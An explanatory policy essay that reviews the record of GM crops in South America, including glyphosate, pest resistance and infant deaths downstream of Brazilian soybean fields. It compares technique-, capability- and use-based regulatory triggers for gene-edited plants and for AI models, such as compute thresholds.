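In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a review of about 900 publications. The committee compared rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac disease, autism and food allergy in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with rates in Britain and western Europe, where they mostly had not. It found no pattern that pointed to GM food and no solid evidence that GM food was less safe than conventional food, but cautioned that any subtle or slow effect would be hard to detect.

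*Biosafety Regulatory Reviews and Leeway to Operate*, an article on African regulation, reports that the committee also found little evidence linking the crops to agronomic or environmental harm. That summary is too generous, because the committee called resistant weeds and insects a major agricultural problem.

Nothing since 2016 has overturned the conclusion about the safety of eating the crops, but the case against the herbicide glyphosate has grown stronger. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic in 2015. Regulators in the United States and the European Union disagreed, and Brazil's health regulator decided in 2020 to keep it legal. In December 2025 a journal retracted one of the studies that regulators had cited most often in defence of glyphosate. Monsanto employees had written much of the study without credit, according to Sur's *Retractan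 estudio de Monsanto sobre glifosato*.

Italy's Ramazzini Institute gave rats glyphosate in their drinking water from before birth, at 0.5, 5 or 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Brasil de Fato reports that about half of the exposed rats that died of leukaemia did so before the age of one, and that European regulators consider those doses safe. One rat experiment cannot settle whether glyphosate harms people, but the lower doses are uncomfortably close to the intake regulators allow for people.

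### Weeds and insects that adapted

Monsanto's scientists argued in 1997 that weeds were unlikely to become resistant to glyphosate. Within ten years of the first GM soybean harvest, Argentine researchers had confirmed resistance in johnsongrass, one of the country's worst weeds. More than fifty weed species worldwide now have resistant populations. Farmers responded by spraying more glyphosate and mixing in other herbicides. In their study of infant deaths, Dias, Rocha and Soares cite case studies in which glyphosate made up 66 to 81 percent of the herbicide used on Brazilian soybeans by 2012, and two to five other chemicals made up the rest. Seed companies responded with crops that tolerate several herbicides at once, such as the Dabeinong soybean that Argentina approved in 2026.

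Insects also adapted. In Brazil, fall armyworm was surviving one type of Bt maize about three years after farmers began planting it. Bruce Tabashnik and colleagues reviewed the first 25 years of Bt crops and counted three cases of serious resistance in the field in 2005 and 26 in 2020. They also counted 30 cases in which the crops had lost no effectiveness, so resistance isn't inevitable within any given period.

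An example with invented numbers shows what a refuge does. Suppose one insect in a million carries two copies of a resistance gene and so survives on Bt maize. A farm with ten million larvae and no refuge has ten survivors. They can mate only with one another, so all their offspring are resistant. If the farmer plants a tenth of the land with ordinary maize, nine larvae survive among the Bt plants and about a million survive in the refuge. Nearly all the resistant moths will mate with susceptible ones. Their offspring carry one copy of the gene, and a plant that makes enough Bt protein will kill them.

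A farmer who plants a refuge loses some grain to caterpillars, while the neighbours share the benefit of slower resistance. Yankelevich blames drought and leafhoppers for the fall in refuge use in Argentina to about 30 percent of Bt maize growers. They may explain that fall, but not why half the growers had no refuge in normal years. The seed company writes the resistance plan, but growers have to carry it out. The province of Córdoba now includes refuges among the indicators in its good farming practice programme.

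Most estimates of the gains leave out the cost of crops losing their resistance to pests. If Bt maize stops killing armyworms, farmers go back to spraying, and the 42 percent cut in pesticide use that Klümper and Qaim found shrinks each season.

### Land and labour

GM crops appear to have caused less land clearing than their opponents expect. Hansen and Wingender found no increase in the area of cotton, maize or rapeseed after approval, and the rise in total cropland after GM soybeans arrived continued an earlier trend. In the main Brazilian soybean regions, Dias, Rocha and Soares found that soybeans replaced pasture almost hectare for hectare, with no significant change in forest.

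Studies of soybean regions can miss deforestation elsewhere. Eugenio Arima and colleagues (2011) estimated that 10 percent less soybean expansion onto old pasture would have cut deforestation by as much as 40 percent in the most heavily forested counties of the Brazilian Amazon, because ranchers who sold their land moved to the forest edge. Demand for soybeans was rising anyway, so genetically modified soybeans can account for only part of this deforestation.

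The effect of GM soybeans on rural work is clearer. Bustos, Caprettini and Ponticelli (2016), in *Agricultural Productivity and Structural Transformation*, used the fact that the seed suited some Brazilian municipalities much better than others. They took the highest soybean yield that each area's soil and climate allowed, with traditional methods and with modern ones, from a model by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The gap between the two yields predicts where farmers had the most to gain once the government legalised the seed in 2003. Because that gap depends on soil and climate, local industry or politics could not have caused it.

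Brazilian soybean farms employed 29 workers per 1,000 hectares in 1996 and 17 in 2006, while the soybean area grew from 9.2 to 17.9 million hectares. In the municipalities that stood to gain most from GM soybeans, workers left farming and manufacturing employment grew. According to Bustos and colleagues, GM soybeans account for 24 percent of the difference between municipalities in how fast farm work declined and 31 percent of the difference in how fast manufacturing jobs grew.

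It is doubtful that the workers were better off. Wages in local industry fell as people came looking for jobs, and about a third of the adjustment came from people moving away. Employment in services did not grow, which Bustos and colleagues link to the small share of land owned by people living nearby, since owners who lived elsewhere spent their higher earnings there. *Industrialization without Innovation*, a later paper by Bustos, Castro-Vincenzi and colleagues, reports that the workers were mostly unskilled and went into the least skilled industries, where productivity then grew more slowly.

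The study compares places within Brazil, so it cannot show whether the country as a whole gained. The FAO's "modern" yields assume fertiliser and machinery as well as new seed, so Bustos and colleagues measured the combined effect of all three.

### Glyphosate in the rivers

The most serious harm anyone has linked to GM soybeans is infant deaths. *Down the River* (Dias, Rocha and Soares, 2020) covers 1,119 municipalities from 2000 to 2010 in the south and centre-west of Brazil, where farmers grow more than 80 percent of the country's soybeans. Over that decade, Brazilian farmers increased their use of glyphosate from about 40,000 to 128,000 tonnes.

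Soybeans bring in money, which improves infant health, so comparing places that spray a lot with places that spray little would be misleading. Dias and colleagues therefore looked at municipalities further down the same river system, where people may drink water that carries the herbicide but do not share in the soybean income. They predicted the growth in upstream spraying from the same FAO yields that Bustos and colleagues used, switching from the traditional to the modern yield in 2004, which they take as the start of widespread planting. They also controlled for each municipality's income, hospitals, health programmes and own potential for growing soybeans.

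The average increase in glyphosate use upstream raised infant mortality by 0.88 deaths per 1,000 births, which is 5 percent of the average rate, or 503 extra infant deaths a year. Deaths around the time of birth made up 56 percent of the extra deaths, and respiratory deaths, a common result of prematurity, made up another 19 percent. Premature births and low birth weights also increased. Laboratory research on human placental cells had suggested that glyphosate might cause this kind of damage.

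The authors then looked for patterns that only a chemical in the water would produce:

- Spraying downstream of a municipality had no detectable effect on its infants.
- Municipalities below the best soybean land showed no unusual trend in infant deaths before 2004, and a rise from that year.
- Heavier rain upstream made the effect larger in the spraying season, from October to March, but made little difference in other months.
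- The effect appeared only where the soil upstream erodes easily, and it weakened with distance, mostly beyond 100 kilometres.

Most of the obvious rival explanations don't fit all four. A general rise in farm incomes, for example, would not depend on which way the river flows.

The evidence has gaps, however. Brazil keeps no record of glyphosate use by municipality, so Dias and colleagues estimated it by dividing the national total according to crop area. Without the FAO yields to correct for this, the link between spraying and deaths is weak, and only one of three versions of the analysis meets even the loosest standard of statistical significance. The researchers had no measurements of glyphosate in the affected mothers' drinking water. They expected to find more stillbirths but did not, and attributed this to poor records. The birth rate also appeared to rise, but this result disappeared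 once they allowed for earlier trends.

The hardest objection to answer is that some other farm chemical did the damage. Dias and colleagues reply that glyphosate replaced close to 40 other weedkilling products or mixtures, so other herbicides became less common, but this does not rule out fungicides. Soybean rust, a fungal disease, reached Brazil in 2001, and growers began spraying against it on a large scale in the same few years. A fungicide would be carried down the same rivers in the same rainy season. The study therefore gives strong evidence that something from soybean fields was killing infants downstream, and somewhat weaker evidence that it was glyphosate.

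Bayer, which makes glyphosate and bought Monsanto in 2018, dismissed the work as unreliable and poorly conducted, and the soybean growers' association Aprosoja also objected, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's most widely used pesticide is linked to 503 infant deaths*. The *Review of Economic Studies*, a leading peer-reviewed economics journal, later published the paper in 2023.

American research partly supports the Brazilian finding. Reynier and Rubin (2025), in *Glyphosate exposure and GM seed rollout unequally reduced perinatal health*, found worse birth outcomes in rural counties where GM seed brought more glyphosate. A 2026 paper, *Perhaps Still the Lesser Evil?*, questions whether the places where American farmers adopted the seed were otherwise comparable with those where they did not. That doubt is weaker for Brazil, where the comparison depends on which way the water flows. NYU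 Langone Health's *Exposure to Weed Killer During Pregnancy May Increase Risk of Preterm Birth* describes a study of 1,450 women, in which those with more glyphosate in their urine in mid-pregnancy were more likely to go into labour before 37 weeks. Women with high exposure may differ in other ways, but the outcome matches the one in Brazil.

Cass Sunstein's method of estimating how many deaths lost income may cause allows a comparison between the infant deaths and the benefits of the seed. If herbicide-tolerant seed saved $20 a hectare on all 17.9 million hectares of Brazilian soybeans in 2006, giving it up would have cost about $360 million a year. At one death for every $7 million, the lowest figure Sunstein cites, that loss would lead to about 51 deaths. Using Brookes's $106 a hectare instead gives about 270. Both are below the 503 infant deaths that Dias and colleagues estimated. This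 is only a rough guide, because the ratio of dollars to deaths is American and a lost dollar probably does more harm in a poorer country. It does suggest that, if Dias and colleagues are right, the infant deaths outweighed what the gene saved farmers.

### Which fears came true

| Fear | Record so far | Did the approval review examine it? |
|---|---|---|
| GM food would make people ill | No good evidence that it has | Yes, closely |
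| Weeds would become resistant | They did, within a decade | Barely |
| Insects would become resistant | Several did, others have not | A plan before sale, little checking afterwards |
| Inserted genes would reach native maize | They did at low levels, with no proven damage | Yes, and Mexico refused largely because of it |
| Farmers would depend on seed companies | Brazilian growers pay a fee on the harvest; Argentine growers may replant freely | No |
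| Buyers would reject cargoes | Europe did with HB4 soybeans, at modest cost | Yes, in Argentina |
| Spraying would harm people nearby | Probably, in Brazil | No |

Regulators examined food safety most closely, and fears about it turned out to be mostly unfounded. There was a clear test for it, since a laboratory could compare one bean with another. The harms regulators missed came from how farmers used the crops, which grain samples would not have shown. Farmers sprayed one herbicide on millions of hectares, planted crops with the same Bt protein every season, and left refuges unplanted.

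Brazil, like Argentina, also split responsibility. Its biosafety commission assessed the plant, while its health regulator assessed glyphosate as a chemical, using evidence gathered before anyone had sprayed it over growing soybeans on that scale. Neither was responsible for assessing how the seed and the herbicide together would affect rivers.

Refusing the seed would have solved only part of the problem. Soybeans would still have spread across South America to meet Chinese demand, and growers of conventional soybeans also spray herbicides, some more poisonous than glyphosate. Brazil might have done more by approving the crop on the condition that river water downstream of soybean fields be tested regularly. The tests would have cost a small fraction of what growers were saving, and they would have provided measurements of glyphosate instead of estimates from crop area.

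## What brings a product under the rule: technique, capability or use

Brazil's biosafety commission reviewed Monsanto's soybean because engineers had put a gene into it, but the worst harm researchers have since linked to the crop came from what farmers sprayed on it. A regulatory trigger is the feature that brings a product under a special rule. A technique trigger depends on how someone made the product, a capability trigger on what the product can do, and a use trigger on what people do with it.

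Most laws on GM crops cover a crop because of the technique used to make it. Canada is the best-known exception. Its regulators look for a "novel trait", as *Regulatory landscape for new breeding techniques (NBTs)* notes, and they have reviewed herbicide-tolerant wheat that breeders made with chemicals, without inserting any gene. The limits on spraying near Argentine homes depend on use, because they apply whatever seed the farmer has sown.

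The choice of trigger mattered less in the 1990s, because nearly every GM crop contained a bacterial gene that conventional breeding could not have introduced. Gene editing has made the choice more important, because it can change a plant without leaving foreign DNA in it.

### How an edited plant differs

The most common editing tool is CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012. Engineers give a plant cell a short guide molecule that matches the stretch of DNA they want to change, and a protein that cuts the DNA there. When the cell repairs the cut, it often loses or adds a few nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, which can switch a gene off. To get a particular new sequence, engineers can also supply a template for the cell to copy.

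Breeders often get the gene-editing tool into the cell by inserting its gene with *Agrobacterium*, as they would to make a GM crop. Once the edit is done, they no longer need that gene. If the plant has one copy and pollinates itself, about a quarter of its offspring won't inherit the gene. From that group, breeders keep the plants that have the edit.

A gene-edited plant may differ from its parent by a few DNA letters that could also have changed by chance. Breeders have treated seeds with radiation and chemicals for decades, causing many random mutations, and most GM laws exempt the resulting plants. If an edited plant and a conventional one have identical DNA, no laboratory can tell them apart.

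### Argentina and Brazil look at the final plant

Argentina was the first country to write rules for edited crops, with Resolution 173 of 2015. Its regulators had noticed the new techniques in the scientific literature in 2012 and wanted criteria ready before the first products arrived, according to *Regulatory approaches for genome edited agricultural plants in select countries and jurisdictions*. Officials extended the approach to animals and microorganisms in 2019, merged the rules in 2021 and updated the procedure again in 2026.

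A developer first tells the advisory committee CONABIA what change it wants to make and how. According to *Argentina's Local Crop Biotechnology Developments*, it can do this before any laboratory work, and the committee answers within 60 days. The committee mainly asks whether the final plant contains a "new combination of genetic material", a phrase Argentina took from the Cartagena Protocol. *Experiences, learnings and perspectives in the regulation of agricultural biotechnology* (Lewi, Godoy and Simeone, 2025) explains that Argentine regulators equate the phrase with an event.

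If the plant contains an event, it goes through the full GM review. If it doesn't, or if the developer can show that a temporarily inserted gene is gone, the plant goes to the ordinary seed register. An answer about a plant that hasn't been developed yet is provisional, so the developer has to ask again once it has the plant. CONABIA can also suggest that other departments consider extra measures for a non-GM crop with unusual characteristics, according to *Global regulatory trends of genome editing technology in agriculture and food*.

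The rule seems to have helped smaller developers enter the field. *Gene Editing Regulation and Innovation Economics* (Whelan, Gutti and Lema, 2020) compared the GM crops that Argentina had approved since 1996 with the products it had classified as non-GM under the new procedure. Four multinationals held most of the GM approvals, and one company held 40 percent. Local small firms and research institutes accounted for about half of the non-GM products, and foreign small firms for most of the rest. These are early figures from a handful of cases, many of them unfinished projects, and staff of the government directorate that runs the procedure co-wrote the study. CRISPR is also cheap, so small firms might have become more active under a stricter rule too.

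Whelan and colleagues also found that herbicide tolerance was common among the edited products. An edited herbicide-tolerant crop can therefore reach Argentine farmers without a GM review, although it encourages the same repeated spraying as a GM one. Skipping the review matters less than it might, because the GM review hardly covered spraying either.

Brazil's rule works similarly but sets out its conditions in more detail. Under CTNBio's *Resolução Normativa Nº 16, de 15 de janeiro de 2018* (2018), a product can escape GM status if it meets at least one of five:

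- The developer used a GM parent but can prove that no recombinant DNA or RNA (the laboratory-built kind) remains.
- The technique uses DNA or RNA that cannot multiply in a living cell.
- The technique makes mutations at chosen sites, and the developer can prove that no recombinant DNA or RNA remains.
- Recombinant molecules are active at some stage, but none end up in the product.
- The technique uses DNA or RNA that does not permanently change the genome.

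One commission member studies the file and writes an opinion. A subcommittee has 90 days to consider it, which the full commission can extend by another 90, and then the full commission decides. The developer must supply molecular evidence and explain how it checked for unintended changes. It must also say whether the product uses a gene drive, a genetic element that passes to far more offspring than under normal inheritance and can spread through a whole population. If it does, the developer must describe at least two ways of monitoring the gene drive. So although the rule depends mainly on leftover DNA, it also requires information about what the organism can do.

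Brazil publishes a summary of each request in its official gazette. Argentina keeps the requests, evaluations and conclusions confidential, according to Marcasur's *Argentina Updates Regulatory Procedures for GMO Classification of New Biotechnology Techniques*. *CTNBio*, by the Brazilian human-rights group Terra de Direitos, objects that editing always alters an organism's natural functions, whether or not it adds genes. Conventional breeding also alters these functions, so the objection cannot by itself justify treating edited plants differently.

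### Mexico's "natural barriers"

Mexico's constitution bans growing maize that anyone has modified by getting past the "natural barriers" that limit how organisms reproduce and recombine their genes, and it names transgenic techniques as an example (Diario Oficial de la Federación). The ban clearly covers maize with a bacterial gene, because bacteria and maize cannot breed with each other. It is much less clear whether the ban covers maize edited to delete five DNA letters from one of its genes.

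A seed company could argue that such a deletion happens in nature, so the engineers overcame no barrier. An opponent could answer that the wording concerns the technique, and that putting a bacterial cutting protein into a maize cell overcomes a barrier even if breeders later remove every trace. On that reading, Mexico would ban a plant that Argentina and Brazil treat as conventional.

The drafting history gives the opponent some support. Imagen Agropecuaria's *edición genética* reports that campaigners complained that President Sheinbaum's first draft could have allowed other kinds of genetic modification, and that she then announced the present wording. If lawmakers had wanted to ban only foreign genes, the word "transgenic" would have been enough. However, a committee bulletin from the Cámara de Diputados (2025) gives a narrower definition, which requires genetic material from another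 species. Congress or the courts will have to settle the point.

The broad reading would be difficult to enforce. The surveys of native maize mostly tested for sequences that engineers commonly insert, such as the 35S promoter, and an edited plant need not contain any of them. Mexico could find edited maize only if the developer disclosed the change, and even then a test could not always distinguish the change from a natural mutation.

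### Europe's twenty letters

In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the products of newer mutation techniques, including gene editing, fall under the GM law, but older methods that use radiation or chemicals remain exempt. The EU has partly reversed this with its *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), which entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from July 2028.

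The regulation puts edited plants in two categories. Category 1 plants count as equivalent to conventional ones and are exempt from the GM law. In these plants, each targeted insertion or substitution may involve no more than 20 nucleotides, while a deletion can be any length. No more than three such changes may fall within any one protein-coding sequence. The whole plant may have at most 20 changes for each set of chromosomes, or 40 for maize, which has two sets, and 120 for bread wheat, which has six. Developers may also insert longer sequences from plants that breeders could cross with the crop, usually provided the insertion does not interrupt one of the crop's own genes.

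All other edited plants are in category 2 and still need authorisation as GM organisms, as do plants with genes from species they cannot breed with. Seed labels must identify category 1 seed, and organic farmers may not use it.

The law also has a capability trigger. An edited plant cannot be in category 1 if its developer intended it to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, however small the edit. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti) lists such exclusions among the reform's limitations. Given the weed problems in Argentina and Brazil, the herbicide exclusion looks like the most sensible part of the law. Its flaw is that it covers only edited plants. The law's preamble notes that herbicide-tolerant crops can produce resistant weeds "regardless of the breeding technique", yet a breeder who gets the same tolerance by mutating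 plants with chemicals needs no GM authorisation.

The table shows how the four rules treat the same kinds of plant.

| Plant | Argentina | Brazil | EU from July 2028 | Mexico, if maize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a bacterial gene | GM review | GM review | GM review | Planting banned |
| Small edited deletion, no foreign DNA left | Conventional | Conventional | Category 1 | Unclear |
| One edited letter gives herbicide tolerance | Conventional | Conventional | GM review | Unclear |
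| Chemical treatment changes the same letter | Conventional | Conventional | Conventional | Probably allowed |

The case in the third row could cause Argentina trouble. From 2028 Europe will treat an edited herbicide-tolerant soybean as an unauthorised GM organism until someone applies for approval, but the soybean would skip Argentina's review of what foreign buyers accept. Inspectors might be unable to detect it in a cargo, so fewer shipments would be rejected, but buyers would have no way to check what they were getting.

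### How each trigger fails

A rule triggered by technique can miss gene flow and herbicide resistance, two of the main fears about GM crops, when they arise from a crop that is not GM. In the early 2000s, farmers in Rio Grande do Sul, in southern Brazil, began sowing rice that tolerated a group of herbicides because of a mutation that breeders had induced with chemicals. CTNBio had no reason to review the rice because it was not a GM crop. Within a few seasons the tolerance turned up in weedy rice, a wild-growing form that crosses with the crop, and the herbicides stopped controlling it.

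Companies can also produce the same trait without genetic engineering. After the ban, Bayer redirected its research in Mexico to conventional hybrids, including short maize meant to use water better and lose less grain (Malacara (2026), in *La prohibición del maíz transgénico no frenó a Bayer en México*). Whether this defeats the ban depends on the ban's purpose. The ban still keeps engineered genes out of native maize, but not the ordinary genes of hybrids.

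A rule based on the final product avoids these inconsistencies only if officials can measure the feature that causes harm. Europe's limit of 20 letters is based on the size of a change, which is a poor guide to its effect. Changing one letter can make a plant survive a herbicide, while deleting thousands elsewhere may do nothing. Robinson and Antoniou (2026), in *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, written for the campaign group GMWatch, argue that the criteria are not adequate by themselves. They are right that counting letters doesn't test safety, but neither does asking whether a gene came from a bacterium.

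### The same choice in AI

A compute threshold, which covers models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, is a technique trigger. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10^26. To do 10^26 operations in 100 days, a developer would need roughly 30,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of capacity.

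Some of the most capable models now fall below California's threshold of 10^26 training operations. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train (Kaplan, 2026). The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes a further remark that many used "considerably less" and reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward good answers. A reply there notes that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more.

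As training becomes more efficient, models of a given capability can fall below a fixed compute threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers need only a third as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train this year would take about 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after.

One alternative is to measure how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, which researchers call its pretraining loss or perplexity. A commenter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, prefers this measure to compute alone because much of the progress comes from efficiency. But Kaplan notes that it misses what models learn in reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity still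 improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. The estimate may not hold for closed models, but it suggests that a developer could get round a limit on perplexity much as a breeder gets round a ban on inserted genes.

A capability trigger would apply to any model that can do something dangerous, however its developer trained it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices simulate key steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. Researchers then measure how much the model improves their success. Developers can decide in advance which result would be intolerable without safeguards.

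Such tests can easily miss a real danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model raises a novice's chance of success from 10 to 25 percent and each group has 20 people. In about one trial in seven, the group with the model would do no better than the group without it. The foundation Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that capability tests were not on track to play the role governments and companies expected. A test also comes after at least some of the training, so the dangerous model may already exist when the result arrives.

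Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, would regulate uses instead. One model can screen job applicants, draft legal documents and write children's stories, and each use has its own risks. They argue that compute is easy to define and measure but a poor proxy for these risks. Their case is convincing for hiring or lending, where a regulator can identify the company responsible and check its decisions. It is weaker when someone uses a model to build a weapon, because that is already a crime and a rule about use can do little until the attempt begins. Argentina's refuge rules likewise depend on farmers to comply, and many ignored them.

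Compute thresholds are easiest to defend as an inexpensive first filter for deciding which models to test. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, officials can check the figure against chips and electricity bills, and small developers can ignore the rule. Many false alarms are acceptable in a first filter, because testing will clear the harmless models, but many missed harms are not, which argues for a low threshold.

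Suppose that 50 models a year are trained with more than 10^25 operations, and five of those with more than 10^26. Six of the 50 are dangerous, but only two of those six are above 10^26. Lowering the testing threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would mean 45 more tests a year. At $2 million each, they would cost $90 million and, if the tests were reliable, would find four more dangerous models, at $22.5 million per model found. That would be a low price if a missed harm could be catastrophic.

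Legislators can also allow exceptions to a threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, a company can argue that its model is safe despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below it. California's law would cover more of the models Kaplan described if a company that trained one model above the threshold had to test its other leading models too.

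## How far GM crops resemble AI

About forty years before AI regulators did, biotechnology regulators had to choose between regulating a technique and regulating its uses. Several writers have therefore drawn lessons for AI from genetic engineering, but they disagree about what those lessons are.

### What others have drawn from the comparison

R. Alta Charo, a law professor and former adviser at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), favours regulating the uses of a technology. In Sullivan, Charo and Kluttz's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, a Microsoft podcast, she bases this on the difference between a hazard and a risk. A hazard is something that can go wrong, such as an edit that changes the wrong gene. A risk is a hazard combined with the probability that it will hurt someone, which depends on whether the edit is in a laboratory dish, a crop or a patient.

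In the 1980s American officials left each genetically engineered product to the agencies that already handled similar ones, rather than create a separate regime for the technology. A new drug needs approval before sale, while a food much like existing foods can be sold without approval, and the FDA can withdraw it if a problem appears.

Daniel Kluttz, who oversees Microsoft's higher-risk uses of AI, says on the same podcast that this approach suits AI too. Microsoft has an interest in rules that don't regulate the underlying model, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, goes further, arguing that existing laws, with modifications, are enough because there is no single AI to regulate.

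The European Union has already tried something close to Charo's approach. *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) recounts that the AI Act began with duties that depended on the sector where a company used AI. After the arrival of ChatGPT and similar models, which worked across every sector, legislators had to add rules based on capability. The rules for high-risk uses stayed in the Act, so the article goes too far in calling this a collapse of the original approach, but rules about uses were not enough by themselves. Charo also mentions a gap in the American system, where agencies took some time to agree on who was responsible for mosquitoes engineered so that they could not transmit dengue. Brazil had a similar gap over soybeans and glyphosate.

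Andrew Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms: A Precautionary Tale for AI Governance* opens by describing GM organisms without naming them, and a reader would guess that the subject was AI. American companies dominate the technology, governments and investors expect it to transform production, science fiction has long cast it as a villain, and a few commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe. The description fits AI less well where Grotto writes that most scientists and policy elites consider the products safe, because AI researchers are much more divided on safety.

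Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, thinks the right comparison depends on the kind of AI. If AI is dangerous and requires scarce equipment that inspectors can watch, Vermeer suggests international controls like those on nuclear technology. If it is dangerous but easy to obtain, genetic engineering may be the better model, and Vermeer advises caution about copying the rules for encryption. Frontier AI fits the first description during training, which takes a building full of chips, and the second once the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then download them.

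Other writers draw lessons from how scientists have governed themselves. In 1974 a committee of biologists called for a moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on safeguards that would let the work resume. AI researchers held a conference at Asilomar in 2017 and produced 23 voluntary principles. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object that this model lets the people who build a technology decide which of its dangers count. They note that veterans of the 1975 meeting gathered again 25 years later, and that attendees concluded the model no longer worked, partly because expert assurances had failed to settle the disputes over GM food. Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser also study the biotechnology safeguards of the 1970s, in a chapter of *Realizing the Promise and Minimizing the Perils of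 AI for Science* (Jamieson, Kearney and Mazza, 2025), and conclude that AI needs continuing democratic oversight.

Europe's protests against GM crops are a more encouraging precedent for campaigners who want a pause in AI development. The protests were mostly small, but activists had powerful means of influence. They pressed supermarkets, and the British chain Iceland gave up GM ingredients in 1998, with other large chains following the next year. Green parties sat in several governments. In June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals, and European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

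There are fewer such ways to influence AI. A shopper could easily avoid GM food, but AI is part of many products, and its developers depend more on investors' expectations than on current customers. The EU's AI Act also leaves member states little room to set stricter rules for frontier models.

Most of these writers use the crops to suggest what to look for, which is much easier to justify than using an analogy to predict how AI will turn out. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear weapons and found similar benefits, including useful concepts and warnings about approaches that had failed.

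### The argument from failed fears

Opponents of AI regulation often make that kind of prediction. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many people feared GM crops.
2. Those fears mostly came to nothing.
3. People fear AI in the same way.
4. Therefore fears about AI will mostly come to nothing.

Marie Boran's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026), a column on the Irish site TechCentral, cheerfully treats fear of AI as the latest in a series of technology panics. Boran's examples include the "monster" computers of 1940s newspapers, the "grey goo" of self-copying nanomachines, and "Frankenfood", a word that Paul Lewis, an English professor, coined in a 1992 letter to the *New York Times*. Boran predicts that in thirty years someone will write a column about the Great AI Panic. In *Lessons for New Technologies*, Marchant argues that biotechnology has proved at least as safe as older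 technologies, and that governments should therefore reject the precautionary principle for new ones.

People feared GM crops, but their fear was a poor measure of the danger. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 51 percent in Britain. Those were the years of mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep, neither of which involved GM crops. Boran cites research by George Gaskell, who found that the amount of media coverage predicted public fear better than the actual risk did. A regulator should therefore not treat public alarm about AI as evidence that AI is dangerous, though the case that it is dangerous has never depended on opinion polls alone.

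Only some of the fears about GM crops came to nothing. The food appears to be safe, but weeds and several insects became resistant, foreign buyers rejected cargoes, and spraying probably killed infants in Brazil. Steam trains had a similar history, according to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026). Early authorities worried that passengers would suffocate at more than 20 miles an hour and neglected the boilers, which exploded. In both cases there were real dangers, but the public and the regulators worried about the wrong thing. Some harms were also avoided because people acted on their fears. The soybean with the Brazil-nut gene never made anyone ill because its developer tested it and dropped it.

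The public is more worried than experts about both GM food and AI. The Pew Research Center reported in 2015 that 88 percent of the American scientists it surveyed thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the public. *Artificial Debates* cites another Pew study in which 47 percent of experts and 11 percent of the public were more excited than concerned about AI.

GM crops and AI differ in how dangerous experts think they are. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly severe was 5 percent on most wordings of the question. Monsanto's scientists expected no such catastrophe from GM soybeans. Even Boran concedes that the loudest warnings now come from the people building AI, and calls this "a genuinely new development".

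Much of the public's worry about AI concerns ordinary problems. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) lists jobs, electricity bills, inequality and the environment. The safety of GM maize as food has no bearing on whether data centres will raise electricity prices.

### Choosing the comparison

The argument also depends on choosing GM crops as the comparison. In 1898 British factory inspectors reported that asbestos dust was harming workers, and Britain banned the last types in 1999. In 1925 public health experts warned an American government conference about lead in petrol, and the United States finished removing it from road fuel in 1996. Anyone who started from these cases would conclude that fears about new products are usually right and that governments act at least seventy years late. Supporters of regulation choose their comparisons too. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates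 Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?* (2025) uses medicines and aviation, where strict rules helped the industries grow.

The lists of failed fears are unreliable. In 2007 Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues checked 88 cases that critics of precaution had called false alarms and judged that only four really were. In most of the others the danger was real or still in dispute, or governments had never regulated it. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would kill "tens of millions" as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million. That figure includes only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated almost 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the forecast was not far wrong.

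Even on a fair list, most fears can prove wrong while the average result is still bad. ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from another Washington think tank, starts from the idea that the vast majority of innovations are beneficial and pose little risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 technologies in 100 each bring a gain of 10 and the other brings a loss of 2,000. Someone who dismissed every fear would be right 99 times, but society would lose an average of about 10 per technology. Kolt (2024) similarly complains that AI rules concentrate on immediate harms and overlook rare catastrophes.

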